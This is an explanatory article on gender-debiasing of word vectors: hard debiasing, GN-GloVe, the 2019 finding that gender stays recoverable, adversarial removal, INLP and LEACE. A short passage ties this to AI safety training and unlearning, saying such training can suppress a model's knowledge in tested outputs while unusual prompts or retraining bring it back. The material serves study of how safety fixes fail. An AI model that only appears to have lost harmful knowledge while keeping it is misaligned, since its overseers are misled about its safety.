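# Debiasing that hides bias, and its parallel in AI safety training and unlearning

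## Word vectors, the gender direction and the first debiasing methods

Debiasing in machine learning means editing or training a model so that it shows less social bias, such as a tendency to connect women with nursing and men with surgery. The first well-known methods for language, from 2016 and 2018, worked on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in much language software. These methods substantially lowered the usual measure of gender bias, but *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found that simple tests could still recover much of the gender information. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend, later found a similar problem in large language models, where training can change a model's outputs without removing the underlying knowledge. How similar the two problems are depends on how each kind of fix works,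 and word vectors are a much simpler case than large language models.

### Words as lists of numbers

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that a program learns from text so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear near the same words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates the idea with simple counts from Wikipedia. "Cherry" occurs 442 times near "pie", 8 times near "data" and twice near "computer", so its vector is (442, 8, 2). The vector for "digital" is (5, 1683, 1670), and the vector for "information" is (5, 3982, 3325).

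The usual way to compare two such lists is to treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Here a·b is the dot product, found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" but only 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". Without dividing by the lengths, common words would look similar to everything because their vectors are long. If every vector already has length 1, the cosine is just the dot product.

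Software rarely uses raw counts. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) showed how to learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day, and the accompanying program, word2vec, became widely used. In word2vec's best-known form, a small classifier learns to predict which words occur near a given word. Training pulls the vector for "apricot" towards that of "jam", which occurs nearby, and away from those of randomly drawn words such as "Tolstoy". The predictions themselves are not used afterwards, and the numbers the classifier has learned become the word vectors. Each vector typically has 50 to 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning on its own.

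Differences between vectors carry information too. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Jurafsky and Martin caution that in analogies like this the nearest word is usually one of the three inputs, so programs have to exclude those, and that the method fails for many kinds of relation.

The projection of a vector w on a direction g is the part of w that lies along g. If g has length 1, that part is (w·g)g, and "projecting out" g means subtracting it from w. For example, if an invented word has the vector w = (1, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.6. The part of w along g is then (0.36, 0.48), and subtracting it leaves (0.64, −0.48), whose dot product with g is zero. Both coordinates of w change because both coordinates of g are nonzero.

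### Gender as a direction

In October 2015, the blog post *Rejecting the gender binary* (Schmidt, 2015) applied projection to gender. Schmidt trained word vectors on about 14 million student reviews of college teachers, then projected the directions from "he" to "she" and from "man" to "woman" out of every word's vector. "Guy" went from the 1,826th closest word to "she" to about the sixth. "Bossy" had been closest to "pushy", and after the projection "arrogant" and "cocky" moved close to it too. Schmidt wanted to see which associations in the reviews depended on gender, rather than to repair a product.

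Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) independently arrived at much the same operation in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, but they intended it as a repair. Companies and researchers were using word vectors in search engines and résumé software. If "computer programmer" lies closer to "John" than to "Mary", a search engine that uses the vectors could rank John's web page above Mary's even if the pages are otherwise identical. The team used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News text, which produced the analogy in the paper's title.

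Their measure of a word's gender bias is its projection on the difference between "he" and "she":

bias(w) = w·(he − she)

A projection far from zero, whether positive or negative, means that a word leans strongly toward one gender. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" fell at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the "he" end. To check whether the projections reflected human stereotypes, the team asked American crowd workers to rate the same occupations by gender stereotype. The ratings and projections had a rank correlation of 0.51, which is moderate agreement.

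### Hard debiasing, step by step

The main method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, hard debiasing, edits existing word vectors. It first estimates the gender direction from several word pairs, because any single pair is noisy. "Man", for example, is also an exclamation and a verb. The team subtracted one vector from the other in each of ten pairs, including she/he, woman/man, daughter/son and Mary/John. They then extracted the first principal component, the line that accounts for the most variation in those differences. This one line accounted for most of the total variation. Scaled to length 1, it is the gender direction g. Later papers often write g as he − she, though it pools all ten pairs.

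The next step is to decide which words should keep their gender, such as "queen" and "father", and which should be neutral, such as "nurse". The team picked 218 gendered words using dictionary definitions, trained a classifier on them, and used it to extend the list to 6,449 words out of three million. They treated all other words as neutral. The classifier was far from perfect at identifying the rare gendered words. Its F-score, which is lowered by both missed words and wrong inclusions, was about 0.63 out of 1.

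Each neutral word then loses its gender component:

w′ = w − (w·g)g

followed by a rescaling to length 1. After this w′·g = 0, so by the team's own measure the word has no gender left.

That still leaves a problem with the gendered words. "Babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and part of that gap came from differences between the two grandparents that do not lie along g. So the last step, which the team named "equalize", makes the members of each chosen pair identical except for gender. It averages the two vectors, removes the gender part of the average to get a vector ν, and sets

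grandmother = ν + s·g, grandfather = ν − s·g, where s = √(1 − |ν|²)

The factor s gives both vectors length 1. Any neutral word w has w·g = 0, so its dot product with the vector for either "grandmother" or "grandfather" is w·ν, and the algebra guarantees that it is equally close to both. But equalizing removes useful distinctions, such as the fact that "to grandfather a regulation" is a phrase and "to grandmother a regulation" is not. The team therefore also offered a softer version, which trades bias reduction against keeping the original distances, but it reduced bias less.

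The debiasing appeared to work in experiments. The share of the 150 top-scoring she–he analogies that a majority of ten crowd workers judged to be stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the edited ones completed it with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed, which mattered to anyone who wanted to keep using the vectors.

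Bolukbasi and colleagues also identified a problem that their method did not clearly solve, which they called indirect bias. For example, "receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", although none of the three words is gendered by definition. They measured indirect bias as the fraction of the similarity between two words that disappears when g is projected out of both, which was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball". They had no independent way to check such figures, and because the score relies on g, it misses any gendered association that lies along another direction. They could offer only an example of what debiasing changed. "Receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out of the five occupations nearest the softball end of the softball–football scale, and "infielder" and "major leaguer" came in, but "bookkeeper", eighth on their list of most female occupations, was still among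 the five, in fourth place.

### GN-GloVe

*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) argues that hard debiasing carries over any mistakes made by the classifier that picks the neutral words, and that it removes gender information that medicine or social science may need. Kai-Wei Chang, who co-wrote the paper, had also helped to invent hard debiasing. The paper's alternative, GN-GloVe, collects gender information in a known part of each word's vector during training. It builds on GloVe, another widely used method, which fits word vectors to a table of how often words occur near one another.

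Each GN-GloVe vector has two parts: a single coordinate reserved for gender, and all the remaining coordinates, which should be neutral. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

- J_G is the ordinary GloVe objective, which makes the vectors useful in the first place.
- J_D falls as words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition move apart in the gender coordinate.
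- J_E adds up, over the neutral words, the squared projection of the remaining coordinates on a gender direction. The program re-estimates this direction at the start of each pass through the data, by averaging the differences between paired words.

The second term moves gender information into the reserved coordinate, and the third moves it out of the others. Users can then keep or drop that coordinate, which the literature review *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) describes as an advantage. The review also expresses doubt that either approach carries over to languages with grammatical gender. GN-GloVe also requires training from scratch, so it can't be used on existing vectors, as *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) points out.

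Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on the average projection of occupation words and on a practical task, coreference resolution, in which a program works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", "he" refers to the CEO. A biased system does worse when the sentence has "she" instead, and the difference in its performance on the two kinds of sentence measures the bias.

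| Vectors | Average projection on he − she | Coreference gap (points of F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.080 | 30.2 |
| GloVe after hard debiasing | 0.019 | 15.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 0.052 | 20.5 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate | – | 16.1 |

Hard debiasing removed about three quarters of the projection and about half of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may come from the coreference system's own training text, so the comparison suggests, but does not show, that the projection and the behaviour people care about are different quantities.

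Gonen and Goldberg observe that both methods nonetheless define a neutral word's bias as the size of its projection on the gender direction. Hard debiasing sets this projection to zero, and GN-GloVe trains it downwards. A low projection afterwards is therefore weak evidence that bias has been removed. The crowd ratings and the coreference test are better evidence because neither simply measures the quantity the methods were designed to reduce.

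### Outputs, representations and weights

Word2vec and GloVe give each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. A large language model instead computes new vectors for each word in its context at each layer, which makes it harder to say where a bias or a piece of knowledge is. It may be in the model's outputs (the text or decisions it produces), its representations (the internal numbers it computes for a particular input), or its weights (the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs). Representations and weights are distinct in a language model, but in word2vec they are the same thing because the learned weights are the word vectors, so editing the vector for "nurse" edits the model.

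Alignment researchers mostly study fixes applied to a model that has finished pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Safety training is further training that teaches the model to avoid harmful output, for instance by refusing a request for instructions to make a weapon. Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without the expense of retraining it from scratch on data that leaves that knowledge out.

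Outputs are the easiest to check, because one can question the model and read its answers. Researchers usually check representations with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers to predict some property of the input. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the representations contain information about that property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the ways this method can mislead. A powerful probe may memorise its training examples, so careful experimenters also train it on randomly shuffled labels and report the difference in accuracy. Even a sound positive result is a correlation and doesn't show whether the model uses the information. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because another kind of classifier might have succeeded.

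Weights are even harder to inspect. A model may compute nothing suspicious on every test prompt and still store knowledge that an unusual prompt or a little retraining brings back. Suppression means that a trait no longer shows in the tested output but someone can still recover it from the model. Removal means that nobody can recover it, a claim that only makes sense relative to a stated set of tests. For a debiased word vector, a zero projection on g is one such test, and a classifier that uses the whole vector is a harder one.

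## The 2019 finding that debiased word vectors still encode gender

In June 2019, Gonen and Goldberg published a paper testing two sets of debiased vectors, GN-GloVe and the Google News word2vec vectors after hard debiasing. In every test they ran, a program that ignored the gender direction could still predict whether a word had leaned male or female before debiasing.

They compared each set of debiased vectors with a biased counterpart. The counterpart for hard debiasing was the same vectors before the edit, and for GN-GloVe it was ordinary GloVe trained on the same text. From the 50,000 most frequent words, they removed words with capitals, digits or punctuation, words longer than 20 characters, and words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen". That left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. They measured a word's original bias by its projection on he − she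 in the biased vectors.

### The tests and their results

The simplest test was clustering. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and ran k-means on the words' debiased vectors. K-means sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups by closeness, without using labels. With two groups, the split matched the words' original bias for 92.5% of them after hard debiasing and for 85.6% with GN-GloVe. Chance is about 50%, and the score can't fall below 50% because the groups are unlabeled and are matched to the genders in whichever way fits better.

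Their second test used a support vector machine, a standard classifier that does learn from labels. They took the 5,000 most biased words, again half from each side, and trained a version that can draw curved boundaries on 1,000 of them. It then predicted the original lean of the other 4,000, where guessing would get half right. With the hard-debiased vectors it made about 445 mistakes, against 70 with the original vectors. With GN-GloVe it made about 139, against 54 with ordinary GloVe.

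Two further tests used a word's neighbours. After hard debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it still lies near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg therefore proposed measuring bias by the percentage of a word's nearest neighbours that originally leaned male. They correlated this percentage with the word's original projection, first for words in general and then for the occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. If debiasing had scattered the stereotyped words, the correlations would be near zero. They should be compared with their values before debiasing, because even those were not near 1.

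| Test | Original word2vec | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% | about 50% |
| Classifier, 4,000 test words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% | 50% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 | about 0 |
| The same, occupations only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 | about 0 |

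The last group of tests used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It measures, for example, whether female names such as "Amy" lie closer to family words and male names such as "John" lie closer to career words. The p-value is how often randomly shuffling the words between the sets gives an association at least as strong. For family and career, it was 0 after hard debiasing and 0.000077 for GN-GloVe. For arts and mathematics, the values were 0.00016 and 0.00031, and for arts and science, 0.0467 and 0.0064. All six were below 0.05, which would happen about one time in twenty on each test if there were no real association.

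These are the weakest of the results. Gonen and Goldberg give no values from before debiasing, so one can't tell how much the associations shrank. In two of the three comparisons, they also replaced words such as "girl" and "brother" with names, because the debiasing methods already handle the gendered words well. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that WEAT can find bias in a neutral word merely because the male and female comparison words differ in frequency. In their most extreme example, with one word in each set, "door" was significantly more male than "curtain" when the comparison words were "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they were "man" and "woman".

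### Why the information survives

Hard debiasing changes the relation between "nurse" and "she" a great deal and the relation between "nurse" and "receptionist" hardly at all. For two words w and v of length 1, projecting out the gender direction g gives, before any rescaling,

w′·v′ = w·v − (w·g)(v·g)

Debiasing changes the similarity of two words by the product of their projections, and most projections are small. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the average size of w·g across 327 occupations was 0.08, so the similarity of two average occupations changes by only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. Gonen and Goldberg call this their key observation. Almost by definition, most pairs of words keep the similarity they had, so words that shared a bias stay close together.

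An invented example with three coordinates makes this easier to see. Let the first coordinate be gender, with negative values for female:

- nurse = (−0.6, −0.7, 0.4)
- receptionist = (−0.5, −0.8, 0.3)
- captain = (0.6, 0.7, 0.4)

The cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" is 0.99, and between "nurse" and "captain" it is −0.68. Setting the first coordinate of all three vectors to zero makes their projections on the gender direction zero, but the first cosine stays at 0.99 and the second moves only to −0.51. K-means would still put the two stereotypically female jobs together, and a classifier could still recover the old labels from the sign of the second coordinate.

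That second coordinate is a proxy for gender. Setting it to zero as well would make "nurse" and "captain" identical, at (0, 0, 0.4), and erase whatever else the coordinate encoded about the two jobs. The loss would be less drastic in real vectors, which have hundreds of coordinates, but the same kind of trade-off applies.

Fairness researchers already knew this problem from decisions about people. A lender or employer can try to avoid discrimination by deleting sex or race from its records. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this "fairness through blindness" and argue that it fails because of redundant encoding, meaning that other information in the record reveals the deleted attribute. For instance, deleting the fields for "sex" and "interested in men/women" from a Facebook profile almost surely doesn't hide that someone is gay, because an informal study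 had predicted men's orientation from that of their male friends. Redlining is an older case, in which a bank that knows only applicants' addresses can still discriminate by race by refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods whose residents are mostly poor or not white.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this idea "fairness through unawareness", now the common name, and rejects it for the same reason. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) makes the point again about hiring software, where leaving gender and ethnicity off a résumé doesn't help much if a feature such as location reveals them.

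Projecting out g is the same as deleting a column from a table after rotating the axes so that g is one of them. So the survival of gender in the other coordinates should not have been a great surprise. Bolukbasi and colleagues had even taken their term "indirect bias" from earlier work on direct and indirect discrimination. Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge in a footnote that the longer version of the 2016 paper mentions the phenomenon, but they object that it treats indirect bias mostly as a nuisance and never measures its extent. They cite none of the literature on redundant encoding. Their contribution was to measure how much gender information remained in the other coordinates, and they found that most of it did.

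### Measuring bias and determining it

Gonen and Goldberg argue that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it". "Delicate" has no gender by definition, but its vector leans female because of the words and contexts it appears with in the training text. Its closeness to "she" is one of many results. Removing that closeness leaves the others, including the closeness of "delicate" to other words with a feminine stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg still call the gender direction a great indicator of bias, and they say hard debiasing removes that direction perfectly.

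GN-GloVe is the more informative case because it reduces bias during training, which rules out an obvious explanation for hard debiasing's failure, that it edits vectors whose geometry is already fixed. Gonen and Goldberg think that removing bias during training is the right approach. But Zhao and colleagues relied on the same definition of bias as hard debiasing, and training can lower a projection while the rest of the geometry still reflects the text, including its stereotypes.

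Most of the gender information that clustering recovers from GN-GloVe lies outside the coordinate reserved for gender. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran the clustering test with and without that coordinate. Removing it lowered accuracy from 100% to 99.7% for the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, and from 99.9% to 88.5% for the top 1,000 of each.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that projection debiases vectors with respect to the word pairs that define the direction, in the sense that the result matches training on text in which the two words of each pair are interchangeable. The proof requires that the vectors reproduce the word counts exactly, that they keep their original lengths, and that the projection remove every difference between paired words, not just the main component. Hard debiasing violates the last two conditions. Even when all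 three hold, the guarantee covers only the chosen pairs. Debiasing with "man" and "woman" is not guaranteed to debias "policeman" and "policewoman", whose difference may point another way. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why the words still cluster by gender.

### Where the labels come from

The tests are somewhat circular. A word counts as female if it had a large projection on he − she in the original vectors, the measure that Gonen and Goldberg say is inadequate. They briefly defend the choice by arguing that nobody can observe a word's social bias directly in the debiased vectors, and that its projection in the original ones is a reasonable approximation.

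This is good enough for Gonen and Goldberg's main claim, that the remaining coordinates still hold what the projection took away, because the removed projection is then the right thing to try to recover. The circularity matters more if one reads the labels as a record of stereotypes. The projections agreed only moderately with crowd workers' ratings in 2016, and some of the words that Gonen and Goldberg list from their test set are not stereotypes. The female list has "petite" and "sassy", but also "bra" and "breastfeeding". The male list has "rookie", "teammates", "training camp" and "knee surgery", which look like they come from sports stories in Google News. A classifier that only distinguished sport from fashion and family life would do well on such words.

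Both tests also used only the most strongly gender-biased words, about 4% of the hard-debiased vocabulary for clustering and about 19% for the classifier. Accuracy would probably be lower on less biased words.

Later that year, *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) partly checked for this circularity by taking its labels from a separate direction, computed from 23 word pairs in a standard analogy test, instead of the direction that debiasing removed. Debiasing by projection still did badly. A version of hard debiasing that also equalized 2,500 pairs of first names lowered a score for how purely the clusters divided by gender, by 11% on newspaper text and 1% on Wikipedia. However, the labels still came from a projection. Of the 2019 tests, only WEAT avoids that, because people chose its word lists, but it has the faults already described.

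### From recoverable gender to unfair decisions

Recovering gender from a vector doesn't in itself harm anyone, so Gonen and Goldberg use an imagined résumé classifier to explain how harm could arise. Suppose an employer trains a program on past hiring decisions that favoured men, without ever showing it an applicant's gender. The program can learn to prefer some stereotypically male words, and because such words lie close together in the debiased vectors, the preference will extend to other male-leaning words that it never met in training. Gonen and Goldberg consider this a likelier route to discrimination than "he" and "she" analogies, which they call "party tricks". They didn't build the classifier, however, and their experiments show that it could discriminate but not how often a real system would.

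Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, soon tested something close to it. They trained neural networks on online biographies to name the person's occupation out of 28. Their measure of unfairness followed Hardt and colleagues' criterion of equal opportunity, under which people who truly belong in a category should have the same chance of being placed there whatever their group. For surgeons, for example, the gap is

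|P(classified as surgeon | female surgeon) − P(classified as surgeon | male surgeon)|

and Prost and colleagues averaged it over all the occupations. They also trained a second classifier to read the person's gender from the network's last internal layer. Always guessing the commoner gender would be right about 54% of the time.

| Word vectors | Occupation accuracy | Average gap | Gender recovered |
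|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| GloVe after hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| GloVe after "strong" debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing made the decisions less fair because it made a person's gender easier for the network to detect. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in ordinary GloVe their small gender components act as noise that partly drowns out "he" and "she". Hard debiasing removes that noise but deliberately keeps the gender of the other words. This cause differs from the one Gonen and Goldberg had described. The "strong" version projects gender out of every word, including "he" and "she", and gives both members of each equalized pair the same vector. It narrowed the gap, but about three quarters of the original gap remained, and gender could still be recovered 66% of the time, as one would expect if the vectors still contained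 stand-ins for gender.

In Zhao and colleagues' coreference comparison, by contrast, hard debiasing roughly halved the bias in linking pronouns to occupations, although gender remained easy to recover from the vectors. So the same method reduced unfairness in one task and increased it in another. Gonen and Goldberg were right that one shouldn't trust these vectors to be neutral, but one can't predict from a recovery test how a particular system will use them.

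It is also unclear whether all of the recoverable gender should be removed. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for a good reason. Hall Maudslay and colleagues say the same of "engineer" and "car", and conclude that removing every indirect association is not necessarily the goal. Projection can also remove legitimate gender information while leaving bias behind. In their tests, even the best variant of projection raised the error rate on harmless analogies such as boy : girl :: nephew : niece from 9.3% to 27.1% on newspaper text. *OSCaR* (2020) similarly criticizes projection for weakening the link between "pregnant" and "mother" while leaving stereotypes in place.

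### Later methods on the same tests

Hall Maudslay and colleagues' remedy changes the training text rather than the vectors. Their program swaps gendered words and first names in a random half of the documents, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen". It pairs male and female names that are about equally common and equally specific to their gender. This lowered cluster purity by 58% on newspaper text and by 39% on Wikipedia, far more than projection had. But a classifier could still recover the original gender lean of 88.9% of the Wikipedia words. A good clustering score is therefore not evidence that the gender information is gone, because k-means finds only the broadest division among the vectors, while a classifier with labelled examples can pick up a much fainter one.

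Wang and colleagues reduced clustering accuracy almost to chance. Their method, Double-Hard Debias, removes a direction connected with word frequency before applying hard debiasing. On GloVe, clustering accuracy for the 500 most biased words on each side fell to 55.5%, compared with 62.1% for hard debiasing alone. However, they choose the extra direction by trying each candidate and keeping the one that gives the lowest clustering accuracy, so a low score on that test means little, just as a zero projection means little after hard debiasing. Their coreference result is better evidence. On the harder type of sentence, the bias gap was 7.7 points, compared with 19.7 for hard debiasing and 29.0 for plain GloVe. They also report 74.3% clustering accuracy for hard-debiased word2vec vectors, using the same design for which Gonen and Goldberg had found 92.5%. Both figures are well above chance,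 but the exact percentages evidently depend on details of the procedure.

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) introduced adversarial debiasing, which trains two models against each other. One learns to predict gender, and the other learns to do its task in a way that makes the prediction fail. For word vectors, the method relied on the same gender direction as hard debiasing, and the evidence was a few improved analogies, as *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) points out. Gonen and Goldberg wrote in a footnote that they expected adversarial debiasing to fail like the other methods but had not checked.

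Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, tested this, and the footnote looks too pessimistic. Clustering accuracy was 99.4% before debiasing, 88.9% after projection and 66% after adversarial training. The correlation with neighbours' bias fell from 0.884 to 0.693 after projection and 0.431 after adversarial training. Kenna's adversary was trained to predict the projection on he − she, so if the result held up, a shared definition of bias could not fully explain the earlier failures. Training against a predictor may change more of the geometry than setting one component to zero. But Kenna's entire training text was Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, which yielded vectors for 1,312 words. The adversarial vectors also had 750 more rounds of training than the others. Kenna neither ran those rounds without the adversary for comparison nor tested whether the vectors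 were still useful, so some of the improvement could be due to damage to the vectors.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) repeats the occupations test on GloVe vectors for 150,000 words, a vocabulary of realistic size. The correlation was 0.852 before debiasing. Two later erasure methods, which repeatedly train a classifier to find gender and then edit the vectors to make it fail, reduced the correlation to 0.73 and 0.598.

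## Concept erasure and the limits of its guarantees

Concept erasure means editing representations so that a chosen class of classifiers can no longer detect a concept, such as gender. Hard debiasing, an early form, removed a direction that people picked by hand. Later methods learn from labelled examples what to remove. Some come with proofs of erasure, but each proof covers only certain classifiers or ideal conditions. Outside those limits, a classifier can often still detect the concept.

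### Adversarial removal

Gonen and Goldberg had a reason to doubt adversarial debiasing in 2019, because Goldberg had already seen it fall short on another problem. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, wanted to train text classifiers that ignore the author's race, gender and age. Their networks have an encoder, which turns a tweet into a vector, and a classifier, which uses the vector for a harmless task such as predicting whether the tweet had a positive or a negative emoji. As in adversarial debiasing, a second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the author's race, say, from the same vector, and the encoder learns to minimise

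task loss − adversary's loss

Elazar and Goldberg balanced the tweets so that guessing an attribute would be right half the time.

In the experiment on race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which looks like complete removal. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier of exactly the same design on its vectors. This one reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. The other tasks gave similar results:

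| Task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, ordinary training | Fresh classifier, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

So adversarial training removed some of the information, but very little for gender and age. A likely reason for the misleading score is that the adversary trains against an encoder that changes at every step, while a fresh classifier trains on a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. The best result for race on the emoji task was 54.8%, with five adversaries, and no setting worked well for every attribute.

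These leaks are small, and 56% accuracy reveals little about any one author. But the adversary's own score had suggested no leak at all. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that one should always train a separate classifier afterwards rather than trust that score.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, combined projection with learned classifiers. Gonen and Goldberg were both on the team. Their method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, has three steps:

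1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. Its weights form a vector w, and its answer depends only on each input's projection on w.
2. Project w out of every vector, which makes that classifier useless.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the edited vectors, project out its direction too, and continue until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the commonest label.

The team ran 35 rounds of this on GloVe vectors, labeling words by their projection on he − she, as Gonen and Goldberg had done. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, and clustering no longer separated the words by gender either. After ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions it removes, a linear classifier was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% after removing the directions of the ten word pairs from 2016.

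A small neural network, however, recovered gender from the same vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, because INLP is designed to block only linear classifiers. Surprisingly, a support vector machine with curved boundaries did no better than chance. Gonen and Goldberg had used this kind of classifier, so their classifier test would have missed the remaining gender information.

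Ravfogel and colleagues also inferred that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, since INLP kept finding new ones. This was largely a result of how INLP chooses directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) projected out a single direction, the difference between the average male vector and the average female vector. This one projection stopped linear classifiers from predicting gender, where INLP had needed 10 to 15, though a nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6% accuracy. INLP had also brought the vectors closer to human judgements of word similarity, but adding random projections to the single one gave the same improvement, so that benefit had nothing to do with gender.

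### LEACE and equal means

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a set of vectors is linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean vector. A linear classifier gives each vector x a score b + w·x. The vectors are linearly guarded if no choice of b and w achieves a lower average loss than giving every vector the same score. This must hold for every convex loss, meaning any loss for which the loss at an average of scores is never more than the average of the losses at those scores. The losses people normally use to train linear classifiers are convex.

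The first half of the proof shows that a linear classifier can't beat a constant guess if all the classes have the same mean. Because the loss is convex, replacing each person's score with the average score of their class can't raise the average loss. That average score is b + w·μ, where μ is the class's mean vector, so classes with the same mean all get the same score, which amounts to a constant guess. The second half shows that a linear classifier can beat the constant guess if the means differ, because making the score vary slightly along the line between them lowers the loss.

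The method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. The matrix W rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P keeps only the part that lies along directions in which the classes have different means, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two classes the formula becomes simpler. If d is the difference between their means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together, then (provided Σ has an inverse)

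r(x) = x − [d·Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / d·Σ⁻¹d] d

Each vector moves parallel to the line joining the two class means, by an amount that accounts for correlations between coordinates. The formula maps both class means to the same point, so the two classes have the same mean after the edit. Hard debiasing also moves vectors along a single direction, but it doesn't guarantee that the means will coincide.

Two groups can have equal means and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that in one group every value is −1 or +1, equally often, and in another group of the same size every value is −3 or +3, equally often. Both means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing. A linear classifier trained in the usual way, by minimizing a convex loss, also learns nothing, because any slope that helps with +3 hurts at least as much with −3. But squaring the values gives 1 for everyone in the first group and 9 for everyone in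 the second, which separates them perfectly. Even a linear rule can beat chance when judged by accuracy instead of convex loss, since assigning every value above 2 to the second group and the rest to the first is right 75% of the time.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the online biographies, using representations from the language model BERT. After erasure, logistic regression, a linear classifier, could no longer predict gender better than chance. Like Prost and colleagues, they then measured the gap between women and men in correct predictions, taking the root mean square over professions. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158. Refitting undid about two thirds of the improvement, although the representations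 were still linearly guarded for gender.

### Parity over everyone and parity within a profession

The gap compares women and men who have the same profession, while LEACE equalises the means of all women and all men. These are different requirements. Imagine 100 women and 100 men, all nurses or surgeons, and a single remaining coordinate with these average values:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Everyone |
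|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3 (80 people) | 8 (20 people) | 4 |
| Men | 0 (20 people) | 5 (80 people) | 4 |

The overall means are equal, so the coordinate is linearly guarded for gender. But within each profession, women score 3 points higher than men. If the scores are noisy, a classifier that labels everyone above 4 a surgeon will miss a larger share of male surgeons than of female surgeons. This could explain some of the rebound on the biographies, though Belrose and colleagues did not investigate its cause.

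*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that when the attribute and the task are associated, an eraser that equalises the overall means must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute linearly detectable among people with the same task label. In the example, where 20% of women and 80% of men are surgeons, suppose women and men had equal means within each profession, and surgeons scored k points higher than nurses. Women would then average 0.2k above the nurses' mean and men 0.8k above it. These averages are equal only if k = 0, in which case the coordinate no longer distinguishes surgeons from nurses.

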